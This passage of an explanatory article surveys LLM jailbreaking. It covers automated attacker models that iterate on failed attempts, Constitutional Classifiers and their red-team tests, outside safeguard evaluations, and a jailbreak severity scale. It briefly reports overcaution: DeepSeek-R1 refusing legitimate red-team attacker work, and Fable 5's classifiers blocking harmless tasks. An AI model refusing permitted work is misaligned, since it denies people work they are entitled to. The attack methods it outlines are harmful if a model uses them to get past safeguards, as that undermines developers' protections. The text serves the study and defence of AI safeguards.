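3. A separate model judges the result, and the attacker reviews what went wrong.
4. It starts again with all its failed attempts still in view.

In the first version of the study, according to Scale AI, attackers built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke GPT-4o on 93% and 91% of HarmBench requests, compared with 98% for human testers. Neither attacker was a reasoning model, so attacks of this kind don't always require one. Reasoning does seem to help, though. In a revision that added newer models, an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on reached 97.5%, and the reasoning models needed fewer cycles than the others.

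Like the 97.14%, these rates are not per-attempt figures. In the revised study, an attacker could try nine strategies, eight of them written by human testers, for up to ten cycles each, or as many as 90 conversations per request. The larger allowance may partly explain why J2 did so much better on GPT-4o than the attackers in Hagendorff's study. The top score in Hagendorff's study was also a stricter criterion than HarmBench's.

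J2's attackers learned more from failure than PAIR's, which had mostly succeeded within two attempts. Kritz and colleagues found that no J2 attacker produced a useful attack on GPT-4o in its first cycle. Against the more robust Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best J2 attacker succeeded on 60.5% of requests, fewer than the strongest existing attacks did. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise describes language models as typically weaker attackers than white-box searches.

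An attack's success depends as much on the instructions given to the attacking model as on the model itself. DeepSeek-R1 failed as a J2 attacker because it took the harmful request as addressed to itself and refused. In Hagendorff's study, which used different instructions, it was the most successful of the four attacking models.

Judging was a problem here too, because the attackers reported many false successes when they assessed their own conversations. Kritz and colleagues switched to GPT-4o for judging during the search, then had o3 recheck its positive verdicts with instructions that no attacker had seen.

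Hagendorff and colleagues argue that such attackers make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models is better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results support the first claim for weakly defended models. The evidence for the second is less clear, because the study compares models from one period and Claude 4 Sonnet withstood nearly every attack.

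### Adding layers around the model

If refusal training is the only safeguard, nothing stops the response to a prompt that gets past it from reaching the user. By 2025, large developers were combining safeguards inside the model with others around it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

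Classifiers check the user's input and the model's output. Developers monitor accounts for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. They can also give only approved customers access to their most dangerous capabilities. If a jailbreak gets a model to name the murderer in a detective novel, an output classifier can still detect the name and cut off the response, and account monitoring can flag an account that has tried 300 times.

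If three layers each missed 10% of attacks, and their errors were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. In practice the errors overlap, since a request in unusual language might get past both the model and a classifier. Attackers also search for the rare prompts that all the layers miss.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented example of the input and output layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write a "constitution" that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model generates example requests and responses for each category. They translate and reword these, add known jailbreak styles, and have a model invent new attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' question writer did in 2022. They then train two classifiers on the results.

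The output classifier has to act before the response is complete, because chat services display text as the model produces it. After each token it estimates the probability p_t that the whole response will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

λ × next-token loss + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t in the first case and −log(1 − p_t) in the second. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. In use, the system stops the response as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold.

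The researchers also trained a version that outputs the highest estimate so far. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, it outputs 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system works, since the system can't resume a response it has stopped. The change also improved performance.

### Tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic mainly tests for universal jailbreaks, a term it uses more strictly than in the suffix papers. The attack must work on the vast majority of requests in a dangerous field and draw out detailed, specific answers. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert would need reliable help with many separate steps and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the test questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

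In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them took an active part. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions. A programming error made one report look like a success at first, because it let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

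The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a version that used less compute and refused fewer requests, tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, and then opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

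*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper of January 2026, describes a successor that checks each response together with the request that led to it. To save computation, a very simple classifier screens all traffic using the model's activations, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. If the simple check takes 1 unit of computation, the full check takes 100, and 2% of exchanges need both, the average is 3 units per exchange instead of 100.

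| Test | Attack effort | Best result for the attackers | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 hours | 6 of 10 questions in full detail | too high for use | too high for use |
| Improved version | 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded (86% without classifiers) | up 0.38 points | up 23.7% |
| Public demonstration | about 3,700 hours | all 8 questions, one universal jailbreak | not reported | not reported |
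| 2026 successor | over 1,700 hours | no attack got all 8 answers in full detail | 0.05% | one-fortieth of a single large classifier |

The hours are estimates from usage logs. For the prototype, the central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The compute figures have different baselines, so the 40-fold reduction in the last row doesn't apply to the extra 23.7%.

The fall from 86% to 4.4% is the least informative result in the table because it was measured on a fixed set of prompts, the kind of test that *The Attacker Moves Second* criticised. The tests with people are better evidence because participants could adapt to each refusal and had money to gain.

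To compare tests of different sizes, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a discovery rate:

discovery rate = 1,000 × (high-risk vulnerabilities found) / (red-teaming queries)

Three vulnerabilities in 60,000 queries would give a rate of 0.05 per thousand queries. The query count excludes users who had 5% or less of their queries refused, since they may have joined for free access to the model. Unlike a success rate, this measure reflects the effort an attack takes, but it also depends on the testers' skill.

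### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Computer Weekly reports the same trend from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with the time rising from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

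In Davies's data, scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models weren't necessarily safer. He attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is the strongest evidence that the layered defences of early 2026 could still fail, and that a person didn't always have to devise each attack. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four of the institute's experts using a custom algorithm on a chatbot that had refused a request about a biological weapon.

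FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards for several developers, tried to estimate the cost of a jailbreak. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts, and ran them all on four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results from July.

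| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower limits, because the search found nothing before it ended. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard, since it used only known techniques that developers can prepare for. An attack designed for one system, such as the AI Security Institute's attack, is a harder test. Still, all four models faced the same attacks, and two had hardly any protection against published methods.

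### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure how much harm it makes possible, and in 2026 the question of harm affected access to a leading model. Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's Mythos models built for general use. The US government responded by restricting exports of both Fable 5 and Mythos, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed, noting that weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. When Fable 5 returned, its classifiers also blocked some plainly harmless work.

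Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale with the relaunch. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own, which covers only cybersecurity. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, it scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components:

- **Capability gain** is what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and models already allow. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
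- **Capability scope** is the range of tasks it unlocks. A 0 means one specific task, and a 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign.
- **Ease of deployment** is how easily someone can put the jailbreak to use.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily someone can find it.

The first two components measure severity, and the others measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

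A jailbreak that gets a model to name the murderer in 95% of detective novels would be excellent by the usual measure, but its capability gain would be 0 if plot summaries online already gave every ending. Another jailbreak that reveals the endings of unpublished novels, but works only one time in 20, would score poorly on a benchmark yet be far more useful to an attacker who can retry. The framework separates these cases. It also compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so one that scores 3 today could score 0 in two years.

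The ratings still depend on judgement, particularly about what an attacker could have done without the jailbreak. The companies that wrote the framework also have an interest in low scores for their own products. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of what testers report, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale could reduce disputes over severity, but it doesn't oblige developers to fix the problems reported. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

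### Robust, or only costlier to break?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to keep safety and security measures in step with development. Four months earlier, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks in its test of Fable 5. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider that level of protection enough for more capable models.

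In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the pause, Amodei argues that developers can't eliminate the risks of AI but can make them very small with the right choices. Sharma and colleagues similarly call defence against universal jailbreaks tractable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful engineering will be enough for much more powerful ones and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

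Those who think safeguards only make attacks harder can cite the AI Security Institute's record of breaking every system it has tested. Davies expects attackers and defenders to keep improving together. Early results from a December 2026 tracker by the security company Gray Swan are consistent with this view. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist and one of the researchers behind GCG, warned that attackers were becoming more sophisticated.

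Making jailbreaks harder to find helps a lot if every attacker has to repeat the work. Seven hours of expert work would deter most people, but once an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can copy it until the developer notices and repairs the gap. The speed of that repair may matter more than the seven hours needed to find the jailbreak. Automated attackers also weaken the deterrent, because they replace expert time with computing, which keeps getting cheaper. However, they tend to fail many times before they succeed, which gives account monitoring something to detect. Published tests mostly measure the classifiers alone, with monitoring switched off or no accounts at risk, so they don't show how much protection the full set of layers provides.

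One developer also cannot solve the problem for the others. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can take it to a model that costs $58 to jailbreak, or download an open model and remove its refusal training.
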